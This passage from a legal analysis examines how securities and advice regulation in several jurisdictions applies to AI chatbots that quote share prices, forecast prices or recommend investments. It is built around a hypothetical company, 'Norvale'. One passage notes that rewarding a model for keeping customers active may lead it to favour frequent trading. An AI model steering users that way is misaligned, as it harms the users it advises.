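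Such a warning does not make personal advice general, as the High Court confirmed in a 2021 case involving the Westpac banking group. Westpac staff phoned customers and encouraged them to move their other pension savings into Westpac accounts. The staff said the advice was general, but also asked customers what they hoped to gain from the move. The court held that the advice was personal because a reasonable customer might expect Westpac to have considered at least one of their objectives.

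Answer 3 is personal advice under this test because it refers to the user's savings. Answer 2 is a statement of opinion about a share and probably counts as general advice, particularly if the user was deciding whether to buy.

The definition depends on intention, and it is not obvious whose intention counts when software writes the advice and nobody at the provider has thought about Norvale. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), where two trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. To decide what one side knew about the mistake, the court examined the state of mind of its programmer. That worked because the program followed fixed rules, so the programmer could predict what it would do. A language model's developers usually can't predict an individual reply.

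AI providers train assistants to be helpful, and people often ask for help with decisions. A court could find that a provider intends its assistant's answers to influence users in general, even if the provider has no view on any particular share.

A court usually wouldn't need to go that far, because the Australian definition also covers statements that could reasonably be regarded as intended to influence a decision. A statement like "put £4,000 of it into Norvale" has no other apparent purpose. The provider might object that a well-informed person knows a language model intends nothing, but the court would be judging how the statement could reasonably appear.

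The provider might also argue that it only passes on other people's information. In 2013, Australia's High Court accepted a similar argument from Google about misleading advertisements in its search results, because users would understand that the messages came from the advertisers. The comparison is weak because an assistant's own recommendation does not come from an advertiser.

Australia requires a licence only from those who carry on a financial services business. The provider could argue that it doesn't, as it could in the US and the UK. The Act also exempts general advice in newspapers, broadcasts and some online services that are available to the public, provided that financial advice isn't their main purpose. The exemption might cover answer 2, if a court accepts that private replies from a public service are available to the public. It can't cover answer 3, because that answer is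 personal advice.

### India: responsibility for tools and tips

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) requires people to register if they are in the business of giving investment advice to clients for consideration, which includes non-cash benefits. SEBI exempts advice given through media widely available to the public. Answer 3 has the content of investment advice, and because it is a private reply, it does not fit the media exemption well.

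SEBI has separate rules for research analysts, whose work includes giving price targets and recommending whether to buy, sell or hold listed shares. Answer 2 is a price target, with a figure and a rough date, so this Indian registration category fits it more closely than anything in MiFID II. The provider could still deny that it is in the business of research.

SEBI has clear rules on AI for the firms it already regulates. ABCAUS's *SEBI fixes responsibility for use of artificial intelligence and machine learning tools* describes a 2025 amendment that applies to every regulated person who uses AI, whether they built the tool or bought it, and however little they use it. They are responsible for the tool's output, for investors' data and for compliance with the law. A broker whose chatbot gives answer 3 is therefore responsible for that answer, even if another company developed the model.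 SEBI's *Assigning responsibility for the use of artificial intelligence tools*, the proposal behind the change, also covered stock exchanges and other market infrastructure.

SEBI also takes action against people who give tips without registering. In December 2025, it issued an interim order against Avadhut Sathe, a trading teacher, and his academy, and impounded ₹546 crore (about $60 million). SEBI alleged that they had given unregistered advice and presented it as education.

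In a March 2026 address, SEBI said that regulated firms and their agents may not associate with unregistered people who give unauthorised advice or make unverified claims. SEBI wrote this ban with influencers in mind, but it covers payments, client referrals and connections between computer systems. An Indian broker that linked its trading system to a general-purpose assistant could be in breach if the assistant recommended shares, even if SEBI never took action against the assistant's provider. SEBI also said that registered advisers must disclose how far they use AI in giving advice.

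### IOSCO's toolkit for supervisors

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members are national securities regulators, published a toolkit for supervising AI in capital markets on 25 May 2026. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) describes the toolkit as practical and non-binding, and says it covers the whole life cycle of AI systems, including generative and agentic AI. The toolkit gives regulators in different countries a common starting point for examining a bank's or broker's AI, but it does not define investment advice.

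The toolkit also doesn't reach unlicensed providers directly. Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026) carries IOSCO's description, which refers to AI systems "used by regulated entities". A supervisor could use the toolkit to ask a broker how it tests a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the broker might then ask its supplier for evidence. If the user asks ChatGPT the same question about Norvale directly, the supervisor has no regulated firm to examine.

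### Answers 2 and 3 compared

In the European Union, Australia and India, a personal recommendation has the content of advice, so the defence of a provider that makes one depends on the nature of its business. The three jurisdictions differ more in how they treat forecasts.

| Place | Answer 2: Norvale will reach 500p by spring | Answer 3: put £4,000 of your £8,000 into Norvale | Provider's best argument that it needs no licence |
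|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Usually not advice, because it isn't personal | Investment advice | It advises in the course of another business, and nobody pays specifically for the advice |
| Australia | Probably general advice | Personal advice | It does not carry on a financial services business; the media exemption might also cover answer 2 |
| India | A price target, which is a research analyst's work | Investment advice | Users pay for software, not for advice or research |

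## What licensed firms owe when software gives the advice

A licensed firm whose software gives advice owes all the duties that an unlicensed provider escapes. Suppose answer 3, which tells the user to put £4,000 of their £8,000 into Norvale, appears in the app of a registered American robo-adviser or an authorised British one. The firm can't argue that it isn't in the business of giving advice, and it would have to meet many duties before its software could send that reply.

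### The SEC staff's guidance for robo-advisers

Most robo-advisers are older than today's chatbots and work more simply. A customer fills in an online questionnaire, and the software picks a portfolio and then manages it. Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017) reprints guidance that the SEC's staff published in February 2017 on how robo-advisers could meet their duties under the Investment Advisers Act. The guidance covers disclosure, questionnaires and compliance. Much of it consists of suggestions, but the duties themselves are binding.

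The staff suggested that firms tell clients that an algorithm manages their accounts, what the algorithm assumes and how it could go wrong, for example by trading more often than a client expects or failing to respond to a long change in market conditions. Firms should also explain any outside company's part in developing or owning the algorithm. The guidance gives the example of a developer that offers its algorithm at a discount because it steers clients into products that earn the developer a fee.

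A firm that uses a language model would find some of this hard to write. It can describe the assumptions of a conventional portfolio program in a paragraph or two, but it can't explain as clearly why a language model picked Norvale. It could tell clients this, but they might reasonably ask why the firm trusts the advice.

The staff also warned firms not to imply that their software uses information it ignores. This matters more in a conversation than on a form. If a user mentions credit card debt and the chatbot replies sympathetically, the user will assume the recommendation takes the debt into account. If the part of the system that chooses investments never receives that information, the firm may be misleading the user.

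Some of the questionnaires the staff reviewed asked only about age, income and financial goals. Some gave clients no room to explain an answer, and the firm might not have anyone who could ask follow-up questions. The guidance suggests clearer questions, automatic flags for inconsistent answers, and a warning when a client chooses a portfolio that doesn't match their stated goals.

A chatbot could do much of this better than a form. In the scripted test by Bakshi and colleagues, one clarifying question removed most of the swing in advice caused by an unreliable answer about risk. But a language model may drop its warning if the client argues, while a pop-up warning appears every time.

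An SEC rule requires every registered adviser to adopt written compliance policies, review them each year and appoint a chief compliance officer. SEC staff suggested that a robo-adviser's policies cover testing the code before and after launch, checking that changes don't harm clients, and overseeing any outside developer.

A language model is much harder to test than a conventional robo-adviser. A robo-adviser gives the same portfolio to everyone who ticks the same boxes, so the firm can test a large share of the possible combinations. Nobody can list every conversation a customer might have with a language model. If a firm tries 1,000 realistic conversations and finds no unsuitable tip, the true rate of unsuitable tips could still be about 0.3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, or about 3,000 in a million conversations. The results also become less informative each time the provider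 updates the model.

### Care and loyalty

Investment advisers in the United States are fiduciaries, which means they must act in their clients' best interests. The SEC's 2019 interpretation of the Investment Advisers Act divides this obligation into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty.

The duty of care requires the firm to have a reasonable understanding of the client's finances and goals, and a reasonable belief that its advice serves them. If the user followed answer 3 and Norvale's shares halved, they would lose £2,000, a quarter of those savings. Someone with a good salary and a separate pension might accept that risk, but someone about to pay a deposit on a flat probably couldn't afford the loss. The firm would have to find out which situation the user was in. It would also have to investigate Norvale, and an adviser who relied on the false price in answer 1 would have a poor basis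 for recommending the shares.

The duty of loyalty forbids the firm from putting its own interests ahead of the client's. If it owns Norvale shares or earns more when customers trade shares in individual companies, it has to disclose the conflict clearly enough for the client to give informed consent. A conflict can be harder to find in a language model. Rewarding a model for keeping customers active may make it favour frequent trading, even if nobody at the firm chose that result.

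Under one of the Investment Advisers Act's antifraud provisions, the SEC can prove a violation by showing that an adviser was negligent, without showing that it intended to deceive anyone. This makes the Act easier to apply to software than rules that require scienter, because the SEC can examine how carefully the firm built and tested its system.

### What the UK adds

An authorised British firm must collect similar information before making a personal recommendation, including the customer's ability to bear losses. If it can't get the information it needs, it must not make the recommendation. Answer 3 would fail here because nobody asked the user anything. The firm would also normally have to give the customer a report explaining why the investment suited them.

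The Consumer Duty also requires firms to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. These obligations don't depend on a personal recommendation, so they also cover answer 2. A broker whose chatbot told thousands of customers that Norvale would reach 500p could foresee that some would buy the shares as a result. The Duty has covered products closed to new customers since July 2024 (a deadline mentioned in the FCA's *Consumer Duty implementation*), so it also applies to a chatbot that discusses an old pension plan.

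A firm is responsible for its model's advice, even if another company built the model. According to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), the FCA does not accept a firm's inability to explain a model as an excuse for a poor outcome. Discriminatory outcomes can breach the Consumer Duty whatever the firm intended, so a firm would need to check, for example, whether its chatbot recommends more cautious portfolios to women than to men with identical finances.

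A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* concluded that the Consumer Duty and the rules on senior managers' accountability would not change after the review, but the law firm expected the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI.

### Five American settlements

The SEC has brought several cases against robo-advisers and other firms that advertised automated advice. In the five cases below, the firms settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

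| Firm | Rules the SEC found it had broken | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthfront (2018) | Antifraud, advertising, compliance and other provisions of the Advisers Act | $250,000 |
| Hedgeable (2018) | Antifraud, advertising, compliance and record-keeping provisions | $80,000 |
| Three Schwab subsidiaries (2022) | Antifraud provisions | $187 million |
| Delphia (2024) | Advisers Act, including the Marketing Rule | $225,000 |
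| Global Predictions (2024) | Advisers Act, including the Marketing Rule; an impermissible limit on liability | $175,000 |

The SEC (2018) announced the first enforcement actions against robo-advisers, Wealthfront and Hedgeable, on 21 December. Wealthfront, which managed over $11 billion, offered to sell clients' losing investments so that the losses would reduce their tax. American tax law disallows the loss from a wash sale, in which the investor buys much the same investment within 30 days before or after selling. Wealthfront said it would monitor all accounts for trades that might cause a wash sale, but it didn't. Over more than three years, wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the accounts using the strategy. Wealthfront also retweeted clients' testimonials, which the rules prohibited at the time, and paid bloggers for referrals without the required disclosure.

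Hedgeable compared its clients' returns with those of two competitors. It included less than 4% of its own client accounts, which had above-average returns, and the figures it used for the competitors were not based on their actual trading models.

The Schwab case was far larger. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab told clients that a disciplined method determined how much of their portfolio stayed in cash. Schwab's own analysis showed the cash would lower their returns under most market conditions without reducing their risk. Schwab moved the cash to an affiliated bank, lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. It advertised the service as having no advisory or hidden fees.

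*SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (InvestmentNews, 2022) reported that clients of Schwab's robo-adviser had between 6% and 29.4% of their assets in cash, which would leave $600 to $2,940 of a $10,000 account uninvested. Schwab paid about $52 million in profits and interest and a $135 million penalty. The total was more than 250 times what the other four firms in the table paid combined.

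The last two cases concerned AI-washing, meaning a firm's false or exaggerated claims about its use of AI. The SEC (2024) found that Delphia, a Toronto firm, had claimed from 2019 to 2023 that its AI used client data to predict which companies would succeed, a capability it did not have. Global Predictions, in San Francisco, falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and said its platform provided expert AI-driven forecasts. It also claimed to offer a tax-loss service that it didn't provide.

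### What the software did and what the firm said about it

The SEC brought cases against Hedgeable, Delphia and Global Predictions over their marketing. It could have brought much the same cases if their software had given every client excellent advice.

The Wealthfront and Schwab cases are less clear-cut, because clients' accounts did contain wash sales and idle cash. But the SEC objected to the gap between those results and what the firms had told clients. Wealthfront had promised to watch for wash sales, and Schwab had not told clients that the idle cash would reduce their returns. Neither case established how much cash is too much or how many wash sales a competent robo-adviser may allow.

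The SEC has examined software more closely in cases against firms that manage money with quantitative models. In 2011 AXA Rosenberg paid $242 million after concealing a coding error that had affected clients' portfolios. In January 2025 two affiliated Two Sigma companies agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. Their staff had known for years that employees could change live investment models without proper approval, and one employee had done so, causing losses for some funds and gains for others. Two Sigma had repaid the funds that lost money. The SEC found that the companies had breached their duty to clients and had failed in compliance and supervision.

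Two Sigma is probably the best precedent for a case about answer 3. The SEC could argue that a robo-adviser knew its chatbot sometimes gave unsuitable tips and kept using it, without needing to show that the firm had lied about the chatbot. However, Two Sigma's problem was an identifiable weakness that went unfixed for years. A firm that had tested its chatbot carefully and still missed one bad reply would have a much better defence.

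These cases concerned documents and advertisements that people wrote, or models that managed portfolios without talking to anyone. None involved a penalty for something a chatbot itself told a customer.

### AI-washing since 2024

In 2025 the SEC's AI-washing cases reached companies outside the advice business. In January it settled with Presto Automation, whose product takes spoken orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had suggested that the product removed the need for human order-takers, but most orders still needed human help. The SEC imposed no penalty, citing the company's cooperation and financial condition among other reasons.

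In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, who had raised more than $42 million. They alleged that he told investors the app used AI to complete purchases, when contractors did the work by hand.

In December 2025, the SEC brought a case that comes closer to chatbots, suing three supposed crypto trading platforms and four "investment clubs" over a scheme that allegedly took at least $14 million from the public. The clubs used WhatsApp groups to win people's trust with investment tips that they said came from AI, then directed them to platforms where no real trading took place. The SEC's case rests on the fake platforms and stolen money, so it would be just as strong if people had written every tip.

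### FINRA and the withdrawn proposal

US brokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that the SEC oversees. FINRA told its members in June 2024 that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology. It has also said that a broker is responsible for its communications whether a person or an AI system writes them, which includes a chatbot's messages to customers.

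FINRA's rules ban exaggerated or unwarranted forecasts and require a reasonable basis for price targets in brokers' research reports. A broker's chatbot therefore couldn't tell customers that Norvale shares will reach 500p by spring just because the model assigned those words a high probability. A general-purpose assistant can give the same forecast without breaking any FINRA rule.

FINRA's annual oversight report of December 2025 included a new section on generative AI. It suggests that firms keep logs of prompts and replies, record which model version they used and when, and have people check the output for errors. It also warns that AI agents may act beyond what the customer intended, and that their chain of decisions can be hard to reconstruct. The logs would be useful if a customer complained about answer 3, because the same question might produce a different reply the next day.

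The SEC's 2023 proposal on predictive data analytics, which Foster and Sherman asked it to revisit, was stricter about conflicts of interest. Brokers and advisers would have had to examine any technology they used to predict or guide investors' behaviour. If the technology put the firm's interests ahead of investors', the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, rather than only disclose it.

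Firms objected, fairly, that the definition was so broad it could cover a spreadsheet. The proposal would also have departed from the usual American approach, which relies heavily on disclosure. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025, along with 13 other proposals.

The withdrawal of the proposal left existing duties intact, including those that Schwab breached. The withdrawal matters most for software that influences customers without clearly recommending anything. A broker might tune its chatbot to mention fast-moving shares because excited customers trade more. The proposal would have required the broker to deal with that conflict of interest directly. Under current rules, much depends on whether a message counts as a recommendation, and a cheerful remark about Norvale's recent rise may not count as one.

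### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

Firms liked the FCA's policy of applying its existing framework to AI, but found it hard to tell what the framework required in new situations, according to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). A parliamentary committee had asked for practical guidance by the end of 2026, and the FCA published its examples on 19 October.

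The examples come from the FCA's supervision of firms, its discussions with industry and the schemes in which it lets firms test AI, according to the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026). They cover three areas:

- **The Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers.** Firms should test results across different groups. A chatbot might do well on average but give poor answers to people who write in broken English or have just lost a partner.
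- **Governance and accountability.** Firms should decide who is responsible for a system.
- **Operational resilience.** Firms should prepare for disruption, such as a provider's model going offline. The FCA also sees a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers, as O’Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*, reported.

According to EconoTimes, Rusu said in the accompanying speech that firms should include significant AI failures and near misses in their reports of major incidents. A firm whose chatbot sent answer 3 to thousands of customers might have to report it even if few of them had bought the shares. Latham & Watkins expects closer supervision and advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples. A firm that ignored a published example of poor practice would find it harder to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm.

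### A regulated firm's app inside ChatGPT

Licensed firms have started to offer services inside general-purpose assistants. In February 2026, MoneySuperMarket became the first UK price comparison brand to launch an app in ChatGPT, and the insurer Aviva has followed, according to IFA Magazine's *The real AI winners in financial services won’t be ChatGPT or Gemini*. A user of such an app deals with a regulated firm and an unregulated assistant in the same conversation.

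A firm that builds an app for ChatGPT writes a description of what the app can do. ChatGPT's model decides when to use the app and which details from the conversation to send. The app returns data and can display its own panel, while the model writes the text around it. Suppose a licensed British broker had an app that showed share prices, and the user asked about Norvale.

| Part of the conversation | Who writes it | Is the broker responsible? |
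|---|---|---|
| A panel showing Norvale at 310p | The broker | Yes |
| Instructions to the model that the user can't see | The broker | Yes |
| The assistant's summary of the panel | OpenAI's model, using the broker's data | Uncertain |
| "So put £4,000 of it into Norvale" | OpenAI's model, on its own | Probably not, unless the broker encouraged it |

The FCA's principle that firms are responsible for third-party AI fits poorly when a broker offers its service inside ChatGPT, because OpenAI controls ChatGPT and the broker supplies only one part of it. The broker may not see the rest of the conversation, and OpenAI can change the model without asking the broker. The principle suits a bank that buys a model, writes its instructions and puts it in the bank's own app.

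The broker still chose to reach customers this way, and it can test how ChatGPT usually presents its data. If the assistant often turned a price of 310p into a buying tip, the broker could foresee the harm, and the Consumer Duty would give it a strong reason to change the app or withdraw it. That reasoning would not cover a single unexpected remark. American regulators have a more developed test for outside material such as social media posts, which they treat as the firm's own if the firm helped to prepare it or endorsed it. Under that test, a broker whose hidden instructions told the model to "highlight attractive opportunities" would have helped to produce the tip.

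Errors can also enter before the app does anything. If the user says they have £8,000 but need £3,000 of it for rent, the model might send the app only the £8,000 figure. The app could then recommend something suited to a person with £8,000 to spare, and the panel would look sound. A cautious firm would display the details it had received and ask the user to confirm them.

In a report covered by IFA Magazine, the consultancy The Folk Group expects assistants to pass financial questions to specialist, regulated AI agents. It argues that general-purpose assistants are unsuited to regulated recommendations, partly because the same inputs must always produce the same outputs. That overstates UK rules, which require recommendations to be suitable but allow two competent human advisers to suggest different funds to the same client. The consultancy's argument for using authorised agents is stronger,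 since they would be subject to duties that ChatGPT isn't.

Firms may have limited power to set the terms of these arrangements. Freeths' *FCA's Mills Review* reports the review's observation that competitive advantage may shift to whoever controls the customer interface. A broker that needs to reach ChatGPT's users may have to accept OpenAI's decisions about how the model describes the broker's products.

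The Folk Group's report imagines the hand-off as "invisible to the consumer", which would be a mistake. Users who can't see where the regulated service begins can't tell which statements the Consumer Duty covers, and many already believe that all of them are regulated. An invisible hand-off would also be hard to reconcile with the FCA's November statement on agentic AI, which called for transparent communication (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*). In the example, the broker could put its name on the panel and say there that it had not recommended Norvale, but it couldn't stop the assistant from recommending the shares in the next line.

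## False prices and the law on misleading market statements

Answer 1, which gives Norvale's share price as 420p instead of 310p, is mainly a matter for the bans on misleading market statements. Most of these bans depend on what the speaker knew, and nobody at the provider knew about this number.

As before, the user lives in whichever country is under discussion, and Norvale's shares trade there.

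### A false price under Rule 10b-5

Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main antifraud rule, makes certain conduct unlawful "for any person" (eCFR, *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*), so software companies aren't exempt. To win a civil case, the SEC must show that the defendant made a false statement or misleading omission of material fact, with scienter, in connection with a purchase or sale of securities. These requirements are listed in *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Pirate Investor LLC* (FindLaw), a 2009 appeals court opinion about a publisher that didn't trade the shares it wrote about.

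It is easy to show that a stated price is false. If an assistant says "Norvale is trading at 420p" when the shares are trading at another price, the statement is false whatever the assistant's source was. Norvale might have closed at 420p on 3 March, but the assistant makes a false statement if it presents that figure as today's price.

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to trade, or would think it significantly changed the information available. An error of 110p on a 310p share probably meets that test, but an error of 2p would matter to almost nobody. The provider could argue that even the larger error isn't material, because the correct price is free on any trading app and a reasonable investor would see it before buying.

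It is harder to prove that a false statement was connected with a trade. In May 2002 Frank Porter Stansberry, editor-in-chief of the newsletter company Pirate Investor, emailed more than 800,000 people offering a $1,000 report that named a company whose investors could double their money on 22 May. The company was USEC, a uranium supplier waiting for the American and Russian governments to approve a pricing agreement. Stansberry falsely claimed that a senior USEC executive had given him the date. Investors bought 1,217 copies of the report, and the approval was announced four weeks later than he had promised.

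Pirate argued that it hadn't traded USEC shares, so any fraud had ended when people bought the report. The court disagreed, pointing to a line that told readers to call their broker and buy, according to Courthouse News. The law has "no exception for disinterested publishers", according to FindLaw's summary of the decision, *SEC v. Pirate Investor LLC, No. 08-1037* (2009).

The court listed four factors that help to establish the connection, none of them essential:

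- The scheme needed a sale of securities to succeed.
- The parties' relationship necessarily involved trading.
- The defendant meant to induce a trade.
- The falsehood reached the public through a medium that a reasonable investor would rely on.

The provider of a general-purpose assistant gains nothing from a trade in Norvale and isn't trying to cause one. The SEC would therefore have to argue mainly that a chatbot is a medium a reasonable investor would rely on for prices. Many people trust AI tools, but a court might doubt that argument when a broker's app shows the real price.

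### Who makes a chatbot's statement

One part of Rule 10b-5 applies only to a person who "makes" an untrue statement. Investors in *Janus Capital Group, Inc. v. First Derivative Traders* (2011) sued a fund manager over misleading prospectuses it had helped prepare. The US Supreme Court held that the maker of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over its content and over whether and how to communicate it. The funds were legally separate from the manager and had that authority, so the manager was not the maker. The Court compared the manager to a speechwriter, who drafts a speech but doesn't take the blame for it.

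When ChatGPT quotes a price in OpenAI's own app, OpenAI is the obvious maker of the statement. The reply appears under its brand, and the Court considered attribution strong evidence of who made a statement. OpenAI also has authority over the reply, even if nobody there chose the words, because authority depends on control, and a company that can block or change a reply has control whether or not it uses it.

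The result is probably different in a bank's app. If the reply appears under the bank's name and the bank can filter it, the bank is the maker of the statement and the model's provider is more like a speechwriter. A data company that supplied the wrong price wouldn't be the maker either, because the Court refused to extend the term to people who supply false information for someone else's statement. The SEC can sue a company that knowingly or recklessly gives substantial assistance to someone else's fraud, but private investors can't.

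*Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019) limited the effect of *Janus*. Francis Lorenzo, a banker, told investors by email that a company had $10 million in assets, which he knew was false. His boss had supplied the wording, so Lorenzo was arguably not the statement's maker. The Supreme Court still ruled against him 6–2, according to SCOTUSblog's *Lorenzo v. Securities and Exchange Commission*. It held that spreading a false statement with intent to defraud can violate other parts of Rule 10b-5. NYU's *Lorenzo v. SEC* notes that the decision also covered section 17(a)(1) of the Securities Act.

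An assistant that repeats a false statement from a web page is also spreading someone else's words, but the SEC can't rely on *Lorenzo* against the assistant's provider unless someone there intended to defraud investors.

### Why an honest error usually isn't fraud

Recklessness is usually enough for scienter, but carelessness isn't. The CFTC's *Prohibition on the Employment, or Attempted Employment, of Manipulative and Deceptive Devices* (2011), which adopted a similar rule for commodities, defines recklessness as a lapse so extreme that the person could hardly have failed to realise what they were doing.

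Stansberry had interviewed the USEC executive himself, so he knew what the executive had said. Nobody at an assistant's provider has comparable first-hand knowledge. The model generated the 420p figure within seconds for one user, and no employee read the reply.

A court could look for knowledge in the model itself. Suppose the assistant ran a search, retrieved a page showing 310p, and wrote 420p. A person who did that would look dishonest, but in software it may be only a copying error. The law normally attributes employees' knowledge to their company, as when the court attributed Stansberry's scienter to Pirate. If courts extend this rule to models, a company could commit fraud without anyone acting dishonestly. If they don't, companies may reduce their legal risk by replacing employees with software.

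The Singapore court in *Quoine* considered the state of mind of the trading software's programmer. An American court would probably similarly consider the state of mind of the people who built and ran the assistant.

People at a chatbot provider know that assistants sometimes get prices wrong, but this general knowledge is unlikely to amount to scienter. One of the first American rulings on a chatbot provider's state of mind came in a defamation case. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because knowing that mistakes are possible is different from knowing that a particular statement is probably false. Newspapers, for example, know that they will print some errors, but that doesn't make each error reckless. Defamation has its own tests of fault, but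 the distinction makes sense for securities fraud too.

A provider's claims about its assistant are riskier. If the provider advertised "live share prices" while its engineers knew that the assistant often answered from memory, a person would have written the false statement and the company would have had the facts to correct it. The SEC would still need to show that the advertisement was connected with trading in securities.

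Private investors have to prove more than the SEC does. They must show that they relied on the falsehood, that they lost money, and that the falsehood caused the loss. Suppose the user sees 420p in the chat and 310p in a trading app, decides that Norvale is a bargain, and buys 1,290 shares for about £4,000. They have paid the market price, so they haven't lost anything yet. If the shares later fall to 280p because Norvale's sales are poor, the user loses £387, but the false price didn't cause that loss.

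### Negligence under section 17(a)

In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the SEC can enforce sections 17(a)(2) and 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act of 1933 by proving negligence rather than scienter. Section 17(a)(2) forbids obtaining money or property through an untrue statement of a material fact. Section 17(a)(3) forbids a course of business that operates as a fraud on the buyer. Both apply only in the offer or sale of securities, and most courts don't let private investors sue under them.

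As under the Advisers Act, negligence is easier than scienter to apply to software. But the provider of a general-purpose chatbot doesn't sell securities, and a false price for Norvale isn't why its subscribers pay.

The SEC has used section 17(a) against people who praise a share online. In *SEC v. Curshen*, however, it alleged that the man who wrote the posts was a paid promoter who was selling his own shares while encouraging the public to buy.

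A broker is more exposed. If its chatbot quotes Norvale at 420p and the customer then buys the shares through it, the broker may earn a commission on a sale that the false price encouraged. The SEC could ask why a firm that shows live prices elsewhere in its app let the chatbot answer from memory. The SEC could make a similar argument against an assistant's provider that took a fee for each trade it sent to a broker.

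### False reports about commodities

The CFTC's Rule 180.1 applies to commodities such as oil and wheat, and the CFTC treats some crypto tokens as commodities too. Much of the rule copies Rule 10b-5. The rule also specifically bans false, misleading or inaccurate reports of market information that affects or tends to affect a commodity's price, as FindLaw's *Prohibition on the employment, or attempted employment, of manipulative and deceptive devices* shows.

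The CFTC's rule is broader than the SEC's in some respects. It covers attempts, and the underlying statute doesn't mention a purchase or sale. The CFTC doesn't have to show that anyone relied on the report or that the price changed. An assistant that says oil costs $90 a barrel when it costs $70 has given an inaccurate market report in the ordinary sense, but a single private reply would hardly tend to affect the world price of oil.

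The rule also requires scienter, which here means at least recklessness. Congress had already protected people who accidentally send false information to a price reporting service in good faith. When the CFTC drafted the rule, Platts and Argus, which publish commodity prices, worried about honest mistakes and wanted wider protection. The CFTC refused to extend the exception, but explained that the scienter requirement already excludes good-faith mistakes and negligence "under any circumstance".

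A fuel sellers' association wanted Rule 180.1 to impose stricter duties of diligence on firms that use automated trading systems. The CFTC said it was creating no new duties of inquiry or diligence. It would therefore be hard to argue that a provider breaks the rule merely by failing to check the prices its assistant gives.

### The EU's lower threshold

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), usually called the Market Abuse Regulation, covers carelessness as well as dishonesty. Article 12(1)(c) applies to information that gives, or is likely to give, false signals about an investment's supply, demand or price, or that pushes the price to an artificial level. Anyone who spreads such information is liable if they knew, or ought to have known, that it was false or misleading. The UK has kept this test in its own version of the regulation.

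A French case shows how demanding the test can be. At 16:05 on 22 November 2016, the news agency Bloomberg received a hoax email that appeared to come from Vinci, a French construction group. It said that Vinci had found accounting irregularities, would have to report losses and had dismissed its finance chief. Bloomberg sent out the first headline 64 seconds later, and Vinci's shares fell by 18.28%. Bloomberg began withdrawing the story eight minutes after that headline, but investors who had sold lost €6.5 million.

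The journalists had acted in good faith, but the AMF found that they hadn't verified the release and fined Bloomberg €5 million. An appeals court reduced the fine to €3 million because Bloomberg had corrected the story quickly. France's highest court for such cases upheld that amount in *Freedom of the press and the protection of financial markets* (2024).

The judgment lists several warning signs that Bloomberg's journalists missed. Vinci normally wrote to Bloomberg only in French, but the release contained legal phrases typical of English. It used sensational language, and Vinci had seemed financially healthy less than a month earlier. The journalists hadn't read all 590 words of the release or seen the sender's address. They could have discovered the hoax by visiting Vinci's website.

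Bloomberg would have had a good defence under Rule 10b-5, because a journalist who makes an honest mistake in a hurry is probably negligent rather than reckless. In France, liability required only that the journalists should have known the information was false.

A regulator would still have trouble applying article 12(1)(c) to answer 1. The answer gives a false signal about the price, but only one person sees it, and that person will probably see the real price before trading. The case would be stronger if the assistant gave thousands of people the same figure. The answers wouldn't have to be public, because article 12(1)(c) covers information spread "by any other means". The regulator also wouldn't have to wait for the price to move.

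A regulator would also have to decide what a provider ought to know. The French courts relied on journalists' professional codes and on Bloomberg's handbook, under which staff had to check that press releases were genuine. A regulator could use an AI company's internal policies and test results in the same way. The courts also expected more evidence for more serious claims. By that standard, an assistant would need to check a report that Norvale had gone bankrupt more carefully than a routine price.

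Article 21 of the regulation protects journalists who follow their profession's rules, unless they profit from the false information or intend to mislead the market. It also mentions other forms of expression in the media, so a chatbot provider might claim the same protection, though it is unclear whether a private chat counts as media. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press objected in its paper *Bloomberg v AMF* that the fine let a financial regulator impose its own editorial standards. AI companies might make a similar objection.

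### Criminal offences in the UK

The UK also has criminal offences for more serious cases. Section 89 of the *Financial Services Act 2012* makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly make a materially false or misleading statement, if the speaker intends it to induce someone to trade or is reckless about whether it might. Section 90 covers people who intentionally create a false impression of an investment's price or value. The prosecution must also prove either that they meant to influence trading, or that they knew the impression was false or were reckless about whether it was, and at least realised that it would probably cause someone a gain or loss. Both offences carry a maximum sentence of ten years in prison.

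Section 89 can apply to an American provider if its statement may influence someone in the UK. But a prosecutor would have to prove recklessness about both the falsehood and its effect on trading. A company is also usually guilty of an offence like this only if a senior person committed it, so a junior engineer's knowledge might not be enough.

The table assumes that answer 1 was an honest error that nobody at the provider had noticed.

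| Rule | Required state of mind | Would answer 1 break it? |
|---|---|---|
| US Rule 10b-5 and section 17(a)(1) | Intent or, in most courts, recklessness | No |
| US section 17(a)(2) and (3) | Negligence | Probably not, because the provider isn't offering or selling securities |
| CFTC Rule 180.1, if the false price were for a commodity | Intent or recklessness | No |
| EU and UK article 12(1)(c) | Knew or ought to have known | Probably not for one reply; possible if the error is widespread |
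| UK section 89 | Knowledge or recklessness about the falsehood, plus intent or recklessness about inducing a trade | No |
| UK section 90 | Intent to create the impression, plus a further mental element | No |

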